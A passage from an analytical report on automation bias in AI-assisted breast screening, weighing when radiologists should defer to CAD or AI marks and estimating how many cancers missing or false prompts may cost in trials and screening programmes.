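A simple calculation shows why following the software more often can be reasonable for a novice. Suppose a question has two possible answers, such as recall or no recall, and a reader believes that a tool is right 90% of the time. The tool contradicts a reader who is right 80% of the time. One of them must be wrong, and the probabilities are:

- tool right and reader wrong: 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18
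- tool wrong and reader right: 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08

When a tool that is right 90% of the time disagrees with a reader who is right 80% of the time, the odds are 9 to 4 in the tool's favour, so the reader should accept the tool's answer. For a reader who is right 95% of the time, the probability that the tool is right and the reader is wrong is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, and the probability of the reverse is 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. The odds are then 19 to 9 in the reader's favour, so this reader should keep their own answer.

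Both readers are acting sensibly, but their scores would differ greatly in an experiment that used only cases the tool gets wrong. The weaker reader always gives the tool's answer, so gets none of these cases right, while the stronger reader gets 95% right. Yet the weaker reader's overall accuracy has risen from 80% to 90%. Some of the gap between novices and experts could therefore arise even if both groups used advice perfectly.

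A reader who misjudges the tool's accuracy can get this calculation wrong. In the Cologne test set, the supposed AI system was right only 70% of the time. If a reader who is right 80% of the time disagreed with it, the odds would be 12 to 7 in the reader's favour. The inexperienced readers rated the system's accuracy at 9 out of 10, so they may have deferred to it when they should have kept their own judgement. However, nobody measured their unaided accuracy, which may have been below 70%.

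The calculation also assumes that the reader and the tool make independent errors, but in practice both tend to miss faint cancers. Suppose both are wrong in 6% of cases, instead of the 2% that independence implies. When they disagree, the odds in favour of the more accurate tool rise from 9:4 to 7:2. But their agreement becomes less reassuring, because they are wrong in about one of every 14 cases where they agree, rather than one of every 37. They are wrong together when, for example, the reader overlooks a faint cancer and the tool doesn't mark it.

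Radiologists do not seem to weigh advice this way. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a paper on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, describes an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists neglected the overlap between their own information and the AI system's. The radiologists also gave the system's predictions too little weight, the opposite of automation bias.

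A reader's average accuracy is also only a rough guide to their accuracy on a particular case. A reader who is right 80% of the time may be almost certain to be right about an obvious tumour but little better than guessing about a faint one. They should defer to the tool more readily on the faint one, provided the tool is better than they are at such cases.

### Weak evidence, low confidence and category boundaries

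The early-stage residents in Ankara had less knowledge for judging the estimates. Even when the estimates were right, they put only 57% of cases in the correct BI-RADS group, compared with 88% for advanced residents. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) also reports that doctors who were not radiologists relied more on AI predictions and were more likely to be misled by wrong ones. However, it notes that the cases with wrong predictions may have been harder.

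Lack of skill does not fully explain why inexperienced readers were misled most. In the brain-scan study, false marks swayed mainly the novices, although novices and experts had done equally well without AI. The novices may have reached the same answers with less confidence.

The Craiova results suggest that confidence plays a role. Residents changed their category in 27.0% of readings where their initial confidence was 2 out of 5, but in only 3.6% where it was 5. The same ten residents produced all the readings, so the gap does not simply reflect a difference between timid and confident people. The low-confidence cases were probably also harder, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of low confidence from that of weak evidence.

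Novices are also used to deferring to senior colleagues, and may treat an AI suggestion in much the same way. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, less experienced radiologists asked senior colleagues for advice more often and returned to their reports more often before finalising them. That study had only four radiologists, but second readers in Scotland also agreed more often with first readers more experienced than themselves.

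Uncertainty about which of two adjacent categories applies could make this deference easier. Before seeing AI output, the Craiova residents matched the experts' exact category in 46.6% of readings and were one category away in about 42%. If an AI suggestion is also one category away from the correct one, a resident may find nothing in the image that clearly rules it out. This fits the heatmap study, where the researchers moved the advice by one category.

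This explanation fits the Ankara study less well. The study's wrong estimates were far from the right ones, and early-stage residents' management accuracy fell most on malignant cases, by 44 points, compared with 24 on intermediate ones.

### Fear of missing a cancer

In the Cologne experiment, inexperienced readers followed overly high suggestions more than experienced readers did. Fear of missing a cancer might explain this. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues suggest that such fear may lead less experienced residents to follow a high-risk estimate.

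The study's own results mostly suggest that fear of missing a cancer was not the main reason early-stage residents were misled. Their management accuracy fell from 76% to 48% when a benign case had an estimate that was too high, and from 92% to 48% when a malignant case had one that was too low. Residents who mainly feared missing a cancer should have resisted the low estimates more than the high ones.

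Early-stage residents did show some caution. When shown low estimates, they placed only four of 25 malignant cases in category 4 or 5 but chose the correct management, presumably a biopsy, for 12. So in at least eight cases, they apparently wanted a biopsy despite giving a less suspicious rating. But the low estimates often outweighed this caution, and the residents chose the wrong management for the other 13 cases.

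The Craiova residents also followed the AI system's reassuring results. When it found nothing, they lowered their category 67 times and raised it 12 times. When it rated suspicion as high, they raised their category 63 times and lowered it three times. In the experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, readers also followed low suggestions at least as often as high ones. A general tendency to defer explains these results better than a fear of missing cancers, though fear may have added to the effect in Cologne.

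### Experience of the tool's errors

The experts in Cologne may have been misled less because they had seen other software fail and learned when to doubt it. They could not have learned this from the system in the study, which was a simulation that nobody had used before.

Familiarity may even make readers less likely to disagree with the AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI for detecting blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported, but by the second year only 12%. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking as carefully, and rates of agreement alone cannot show which.

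General instruction about AI does not reliably solve the problem either. Sánchez cites a trial in which wrong advice still misled doctors trained in AI literacy. Pesapane recommends that readers write one line whenever they overrule the AI system or it overrules them. After a year, they could see from these notes where the tool tends to fail in their own department. The notes would not include a cancer that both the reader and the tool had missed, unless someone added it after a later diagnosis.

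### Experienced readers who lost more

In the reanalysis of the British trial, the six most discriminating of the 50 readers lost the most sensitivity on difficult cancers. This seems to contradict the idea that expertise protects readers, but all 50 were experienced, so the reanalysis compared stronger professionals with weaker ones.

Regression to the mean could also have produced the loss, because the British reanalysis used the same cases to measure readers' unaided skill and the effect of the prompts. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024), a much larger study of chest X-ray readings by 140 radiologists, shows that this overlap can produce misleading results. Weaker radiologists appeared to benefit significantly more from AI when the study used the same cases for both measurements, but the relationship was no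 longer significant when it used separate cases.

The British estimates were also unstable. When Povyakalo and colleagues fitted their model separately to interval cancers and to cancers found by screening, the least discriminating reader had the largest estimated loss in each group.

Yu and colleagues found that neither years of practice, specialisation in chest imaging nor previous use of AI tools reliably predicted how AI affected a radiologist, which challenges simple claims about experience. But they measured the overall effect of correct and incorrect predictions combined. A less experienced reader could gain more than an expert from correct predictions, lose more from incorrect ones and show the same overall effect.

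Some evidence supports the larger gain. Brancato, Magni and colleagues (2025), in *AI-supported approaches for mammography single and double reading*, found that AI support particularly benefited the worse-performing radiologists. Regression to the mean could have inflated that benefit if the researchers ranked the radiologists by the same unaided readings they used to measure it. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, also includes several studies in which less experienced readers gained more, but many of the subgroups contained only one reader.

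Most of the comparisons that bear on wrong output are small too:

| Study | Readers per group | How the groups differed | Software's error | Group affected most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 11, 11 and 5 | Experience | Wrong category | Least experienced |
| Pesapane and colleagues | 2, 2 and 2 | Experience | Wrong category | Least experienced |
| Brain-scan study | 3, 3 and 3 | Experience | False mark | Least experienced |
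| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | 10 and 10 | Training and breast rotation | Wrong risk estimate | Early-stage |
| Povyakalo and colleagues | 44 and 6 | Unaided accuracy | Missing or misplaced marks on 15 of 60 cancers | Most discriminating |
| Taib and colleagues | 10 | No comparison | Missing and false marks | No comparison |

In the first four studies, the software displayed results that an expert could recognise as wrong. A radiologist who sees a mass with ragged edges has a reason to reject the software's benign category. A missing mark is harder to reject because it doesn't refer to any particular spot.

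Experienced readers find more cancers unaided, so their detection rate can also fall further when the software fails to mark a cancer. Suppose an expert would find 70% of a set of unmarked cancers alone and 40% with the software, while a novice would find 30% alone and 20% with it. The expert loses three times as many percentage points but still finds twice as many cancers. The expert looks more susceptible if susceptibility is measured as the change from unaided reading, as in the British reanalysis, but the novice does if it is measured as accuracy when the output is wrong, as in the Cologne study.

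Taib's results show that years of practice do not reliably protect readers from overlooking cancers that the software fails to mark. The study had no inexperienced group, so it does not show whether experience reduces these errors. With the software, novices might have missed a larger share of the cancers they could find alone. Testing this would require novices and experts to read the same mammograms of unmarked cancers with and without the software.

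## What happens in screening programmes

Screening programmes have the real proportions of cancers and software errors, unlike the test sets in most of the experiments. But readers normally read each mammogram either with the software or without it, so we can't compare the same reader's decisions on the same mammogram. Programme records can show whether readers find more or fewer cancers overall with CAD or AI, but they seldom show which cancers readers missed because of a wrong prompt.

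### American clinics with and without CAD

A team led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, studied 43 American mammography facilities between 1998 and 2002, with data on more than 222,000 women, according to AuntMinnie's *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism* (2007). Seven of the facilities adopted CAD during those years, and all seven chose the ImageChecker, the system used in the British trial. Their results before and after were:

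| | Before CAD | After CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled, per 1,000 mammograms | 101 | 132 |
| Biopsies, per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found, per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |

The increases in recalls and biopsies were statistically significant, but the changes in sensitivity and cancers found were not. Radiologists recalled 31 more women per 1,000 but found almost no additional cancers, as one would expect if they were acting on false marks.

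The study could show much less about the effect of missing marks. Only 156 of the women screened with CAD had cancer, and Fenton's team did not know which of those cancers the software had marked. If it had left a fifth of them unmarked, or about 31, and readers had missed a third of those because the marks were absent, overall sensitivity would have fallen by about six or seven percentage points. The margin of error was about six points either way, and gains on the marked cancers could have hidden the fall completely.

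A later analysis of 1.6 million mammograms from 90 centres found a much smaller rise in recalls, from 8.4% to 8.9%, and no change in sensitivity, according to NEJM Clinician. By then, radiologists were using CAD for almost three-quarters of American screening mammograms.

Lehman and colleagues published the largest comparison on digital images in 2015. According to The ASCO Post's *Study Finds No Improvement in Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography*, radiologists read 495,818 mammograms with CAD and 129,807 without it. Neither sensitivity (85.3% with CAD, 87.3% without) nor specificity (91.6% with CAD, 91.4% without) differed significantly. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way, although with CAD slightly more of these were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread beyond the milk ducts. Excluding each radiologist's first year with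 CAD did not change the results, so inexperience with the software does not explain them.

The study's comparison of radiologists with themselves is more relevant to wrong prompts. Of the 271 radiologists, 107 had read some mammograms with CAD and some without. Their odds of detecting a cancer were 0.53 times as high with CAD as without it (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). If they detected 87% of cancers without CAD, that ratio implies they detected about 78% with it. Kaiser Permanente Washington's *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015) therefore warned that CAD "may miss cancers".

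A loss of nine points is hard to explain by missing marks alone. If CAD left a quarter of the cancers unmarked, as it did in the British trial, readers' detection of those cancers would have had to fall by 36 points, with no gain on the rest. If it left a tenth unmarked, the fall would have had to be 90 points, which is possible only if readers would have detected at least 90% of those cancers without CAD, meaning they were unusually easy to see.

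The estimate is also uncertain. The 107 radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD. At the study's overall cancer rate, about 230 of these were from women with cancer, and the radiologists missed perhaps 30 of them. The study was also not randomised. A radiologist who used CAD for most of their work may have read the remaining mammograms at a different clinic or in a different year, and the researchers could adjust for only some differences between the women. The true effect may have been a small loss or none.

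### One reader with CAD against two readers

*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (Gilbert and colleagues, 2008) reports CADET II, a randomised trial that tested whether one reader with CAD could replace two readers without it. The researchers assigned 31,057 women at three English centres to double reading, single reading with CAD, or both. Twenty-eight in every 30 women had their mammograms read both ways, so the main comparison used the same mammograms.

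Double reading found 199 of the 227 cancers, and one reader with CAD found 198. The recall rate was 3.4% for double reading and 3.9% for one reader with CAD, a difference of about 140 recalls among the 28,204 women in the main analysis.

The two methods found nearly the same number of cancers but disagreed on about a quarter of them. The 227 cancers were those found by at least one method, so the totals imply that both methods found 170, only double reading found 29 and only the reader with CAD found 28. A follow-up analysis, reported in Cardiovascular Business' *Radiology*, examined the features of the cancers that each method missed.

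The single reader may have dismissed some of the 29 cancers found only by double reading because CAD left them unmarked. But the same reader might have missed them without CAD too, and double reading may have found them simply because a second person had a chance to spot them. CADET II had no group in which a single reader worked without CAD, so its results cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also counted only cancers that at least one method found, so the 227 cases exclude any cancer that the reader with CAD missed because of a missing mark and the two other readers also missed.

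### Marks that radiologists overruled

Screening programmes can use deep-learning systems in double reading in several ways. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 review, describes systems that act as an independent second reader, systems that sort cases before anyone reads them, and systems that show their marks to both radiologists during the reading. When the system is an independent reader, the human readers may not see its output until they meet to settle a disagreement. The output can't mislead them before they see it, but they can still respond badly to it at the meeting.

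ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 54,991 women, recorded how radiologists responded to computer prompts. Lunit's software read every mammogram alongside two radiologists at Capio St Göran Hospital in Stockholm, according to *Study finds radiologists less likely to recall breast cancer cases* (Iversen, 2025). If the software or either radiologist flagged an examination, radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman.

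Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* gives the results of those discussions. The radiologists recalled 14.2% of the women whom only one radiologist had flagged, and 4.6% of those whom only the AI system had flagged. But among the women recalled, 22% of those flagged by the AI system had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those flagged by one radiologist.

For every 1,000 women flagged by one radiologist alone, the discussion led to 142 recalls and the detection of about five cancers, compared with 46 recalls and about ten cancers for every 1,000 flagged by the AI system alone. In both groups only one of the three readers had flagged the woman, but the radiologists evidently required stronger evidence to recall her when that reader was the AI system than when it was a colleague.

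AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports the researchers' concern that radiologists had agreed too little with the system when it was right, which is the reverse of automation bias, as well as too much when it was wrong.

The 22% alone does not prove that the radiologists rejected too many marks. If they recalled only the most convincing cases, a large share of the recalled women would have cancer even if none of the rejected cases were cancer. Whether they rejected too many depends on how many cancers were among the other 95.4%, which cannot be determined from the decisions at the meeting.

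A prospective NHS study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, produced nearly the same figures, but its researchers interpreted them more favourably. An AI system flagged 1,345 examinations for an additional review. Senior readers recalled 55 of the women (4.1%), of whom 11 (20%) had cancer. The researchers concluded that readers were "willing and able" to assess the AI opinion critically and override it quickly. More than half of the dismissals came after the reader had looked at earlier mammograms, which the system did not use.

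### Arbitration with an AI second reader

A larger NHS study had enough follow-up to count the cancers among rejected marks. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) replaced the second reader with Google's system on past mammograms from two London centres. Examinations from 45,602 women were usable. When a centre's rules required arbitration, two readers from a group of 22 made a new decision, both for the original pair of human opinions and for the first reader's opinion combined with the AI output.

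The pairs looked at the current and earlier mammograms before they saw any marks or paperwork. They had practised on 100 cases that showed the system's decision next to the correct answer, so they were better prepared than most readers in the laboratory experiments.

Overall accuracy was similar whether the second reader was AI or a person. Sensitivity was 49.2% with AI and 48.0% with a human second reader, and specificity was 96.8% and 96.5%, respectively. Sensitivity looks low because the researchers counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including interval cancers and those found at the next screening round.

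Arbitration removed most of the AI system's advantage on these later cancers. Before arbitration, either the first reader or the system had flagged 32.4% of the interval cancers, compared with 15.4% for two human readers. Arbitration reduced these figures to 8.8% and 5.9%. The arbitrators overruled the system on 93 women who had or later developed cancer: 13 whose cancer the original screening had found, 28 with interval cancers and 52 with cancers found at the next round.

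Not all of these suggestions were good. Experts could locate the cancer on the images of 84 women. The AI had marked only the wrong place in 36 of them and only the right place in another 24. The remaining 24 had both right and wrong marks, or a second cancer that the system had not located. The arbitrators also rejected the system's recall of 2,307 healthy women, so they were right 96% of the time when they overruled it.

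The same results give a rough view of the opposite case, in which a person flagged a cancer and the software did not. The original screening had found 352 cancers, and the system marked something in 94.3% of these cases, which leaves about 20 unmarked. The percentages for each stage imply the following:

| Cancers found by the original screening | With an AI mark | Without an AI mark |
|---|---|---|
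| Total | 332 | 20 |
| Flagged by neither the first reader nor AI | 0 | 3 |
| Lost at arbitration | 13 | 11 |
| Recalled | 319 | 6 |

The first reader flagged about 17 of the 20 unmarked cancers, but the arbitrators turned down 11 of those 17. They turned down only 13 of the 332 marked cancers. In the version with two human readers, they turned down 26 of the 352, so the number of cancers recalled after arbitration was almost the same, at 325 with AI and 326 without.

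This looks like the laboratory effect, but the evidence is weaker than it appears. The 17 cancers were probably fainter than average, and arbitrators might have rejected many of them even with two human opinions. A fair test would compare the decisions about those same 17 women in the two versions. Even then, the AI version would have replaced a colleague's opinion with a machine's, so losing a second person's support might do as much harm as the missing mark.

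The first readings in this study were historical, made before anyone had seen any AI output, so the study cannot show whether a first reader would search differently when using AI. A companion study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, has the same limit. It reported 40 cancers that two people had detected and that one person plus the AI system missed. These were missed because the AI had replaced a person who would have noticed them, not because it had misled anyone.

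### Why readers may dispute a mark but accept its absence

These results seem to contradict the eye-tracking study, even though both studies used the same company's software. British readers appeared to trust the AI system too much when it marked nothing, while Swedish radiologists appeared to trust it too little when it marked something.

The two habits are compatible. A reader can examine a marked spot, compare it with the previous mammogram and find a reason to dismiss it, such as the lump not having changed in three years. When the software fails to mark a spot, the reader has no prompt to check.

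Experience also reinforces both habits, much as it reinforced trust in an unmarked CAD printout. In the study by Warren and colleagues, the system marked nothing on 93% of healthy women's mammograms. Going by its published rates, an examination without marks had about a 1 in 2,100 chance of showing a cancer that the original screening had found. A reader who rejected a mark that no colleague supported would also nearly always be right.

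Screening programmes send disputed marks to a meeting, where two or more people review them deliberately. But if a reader sees no marks and dismisses a doubt, there is no disagreement to prompt a meeting, and the mistake goes unrecorded until the woman returns with cancer.

Both habits lead to fewer recalls. A reader with both would benefit less than they could from the software's correct marks and still be misled by its misses. It isn't certain that the same readers have both, since no study has measured the two habits in the same group of readers under working conditions.

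### Simulating automation bias

Researchers in the Australian state of Victoria published a simulation in 2024. It used 149,105 past screening episodes with known outcomes, along with the original readers' decisions and the output of the researchers' own AI system. Victoria's ordinary double reading, in which a third reader settles disagreements, had a sensitivity of 79.8%, compared with 66.3% for the average individual reader and 75.0% for the AI system alone.

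They then altered the human decisions to imitate the system's influence. When a reader and the system disagreed, the simulated reader switched to the system's answer a certain percentage of the time. In one version, the reader switched regardless of who was right, which the researchers treated as automation bias. In the others, the reader switched either only when the system was right or only when it was wrong.

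The harm depended on where in the process people saw the output:

- When AI replaced one of the first two readers, only the third reader could be influenced. Sensitivity was 82.3% with no influence at all, and the third reader had to adopt the system's answer in roughly 30% of disagreements before it fell below the ordinary 79.8%.
- When AI sorted the cases and then advised every reader, sensitivity fell to about 73% if readers switched in half of the disagreements where the system was wrong.
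- With one reader and no colleague, switching regardless of who was right improved the results, because the system was better than the average reader.

The last result matches the earlier calculation about when a reader should give way.

Such a simulation can estimate the effect of a given amount of bias, but not how much bias real readers have, because the researchers chose the percentages. The simulated readers were also equally ready to adopt a recall and an all-clear, whereas the Swedish and British results suggest that real readers adopt all-clears more easily. If the simulated readers did the same, they would recall fewer women, and sensitivity would fall sooner than the 30% figure implies.

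### Interval cancers in the MASAI trial

The strongest evidence on the net effect of AI comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. In the AI group, a risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. According to Lund University, the system also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, so they were exposed to both kinds of wrong prompt.

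Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, followed the women for cancers diagnosed after a normal result. This is the right way to look for harm, because a cancer missed because the AI did not mark it should eventually be found as an interval cancer or at the next screening round. The interval cancer rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). Epocrates reports that sensitivity was significantly higher with AI than the 73.8% achieved by double reading (p = 0.031), and that specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

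The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes this as a 12% reduction, but chance could easily produce a difference of 11. By a rough calculation, the true effect could be anywhere from a third fewer interval cancers to almost a fifth more. The trial met its aim of showing that AI was not appreciably worse.

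So the laboratory effect, if it occurred in MASAI, was not large enough to outweigh the system's benefits. The interval cancer rate measures only the net result of the software's harms and benefits. Radiologists might have recalled some of the 82 women if they had read the mammograms without the software, while the software may have helped other radiologists find cancers that would have become interval cancers under double reading.

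Examining which of the 82 cancers the system left unmarked would not isolate the prompts' influence on readers. The researchers could run the system on the other group's mammograms and compare similar cancers, but the women in that group had two readers, while many in the AI group had only one. Any difference would combine the effect of the prompts with the effect of having one fewer reader.

### How many cancers might wrong prompts cost?

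Laboratory figures can be scaled to screening proportions. Suppose that 10,000 women attend and 80 have a cancer that screening could find, which matches the rate of 8.0 per 1,000 that NEJM Clinician gives for CADET II. One reader uses AI to examine each mammogram, and the AI fails to mark eight of the 80 cancers.

If the reader's sensitivity on those eight falls from 71% to 39%, as the median did in the eye-tracking study, the loss is

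8 × (0.71 − 0.39) = 2.6 cancers.

The reader can offset this loss by detecting 2.6 more of the other 72 cancers, which raises sensitivity on them by about 3.6 percentage points (2.6/72). In general, if the system misses a share *m* of cancers and the reader's sensitivity on those falls by *L* points, sensitivity on the rest must rise by *L* × *m*/(1 − *m*) points to offset the loss.

The answer depends heavily on both quantities. The table also includes a fall of 12 points, the rough estimate of the loss in the eye-tracking study after allowing for a general reluctance to recall:

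| Cancers AI misses, of 80 | Lost if sensitivity falls 32 points | Gain needed on the rest | Lost if it falls 12 points | Gain needed on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.7 points | 0.5 | 0.6 points |
| 8 | 2.6 | 3.6 points | 1.0 | 1.3 points |
| 20 | 6.4 | 10.7 points | 2.4 | 4.0 points |

Google's system in the London study missed about 6% of the cancers found at screening, close to the figure in the top row. The bottom row resembles the CAD system in the British trial and may help explain why CAD brought so little net benefit even when readers followed its correct marks.

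Gains of two to four points seem achievable with current systems. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported that American general radiologists' recall rate rose from 9.06% to 10.4% with AI, while the share of recalled women who had cancer rose from 3.38% to 3.89%. Multiplying these rates gives 3.1 cancers detected per 1,000 women without AI and 4.0 with it. If the women in the two periods or groups had a similar risk, AI led to the detection of about ten more cancers per 10,000 women, after subtracting any missed because of wrong prompts. There were also about 134 more recalls per 10,000 women.

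The example assumes that ten people's behaviour in a test applies to ordinary work. A reader who would recall 71% of such cancers in a test may well recall fewer in the clinic, leaving fewer detections for a missing prompt to prevent. But the rarity of cancer in real screening could make a missing prompt more harmful. The calculation also treats all cancers as equally important, although finding a small, slow-growing cancer three years late probably does less harm than finding an aggressive one that late.

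The assumption that matters most for England is that only one reader examines each mammogram. If two readers examine every mammogram, miss cancers independently, and recall the woman when either is suspicious, they would detect 1 − 0.29², or 92%, of the eight cancers without AI. If both see the AI output and each detects only 39%, together they detect 1 − 0.61², or 63%. The loss is 2.3 cancers, only slightly less than with one reader. If only one sees the output, the loss is about 0.7. A second reader therefore protects women from a missing prompt mainly when that reader has not seen the AI output.

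If AI replaced the second reader, about 1.6 fewer of the eight cancers would be detected, even if the remaining reader never saw the AI's output, because the AI by definition cannot help detect cancers it misses. A second person adds less than these figures imply, because real readers tend to overlook the same faint cancers and arbitration would remove some of the benefit.

A trial could measure the loss directly if the software analysed every mammogram but showed its output for only a random half. Researchers could then compare how often readers recalled women whose cancers the software had missed, with and without its output. An American trial called PRISM has part of this design. It will randomly assign mammograms to a radiologist alone or to a radiologist with AI, according to Raths in *How Effective Could AI Be as a Co-Pilot in Reading Mammography?*

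Such a trial would need about 37 missed cancers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 71% to 39%. With eight such cancers per 10,000 women, that means roughly 46,000 women in each group, nearly as many as in MASAI. Detecting a fall of 12 percentage points would take about 300,000 women in each group.
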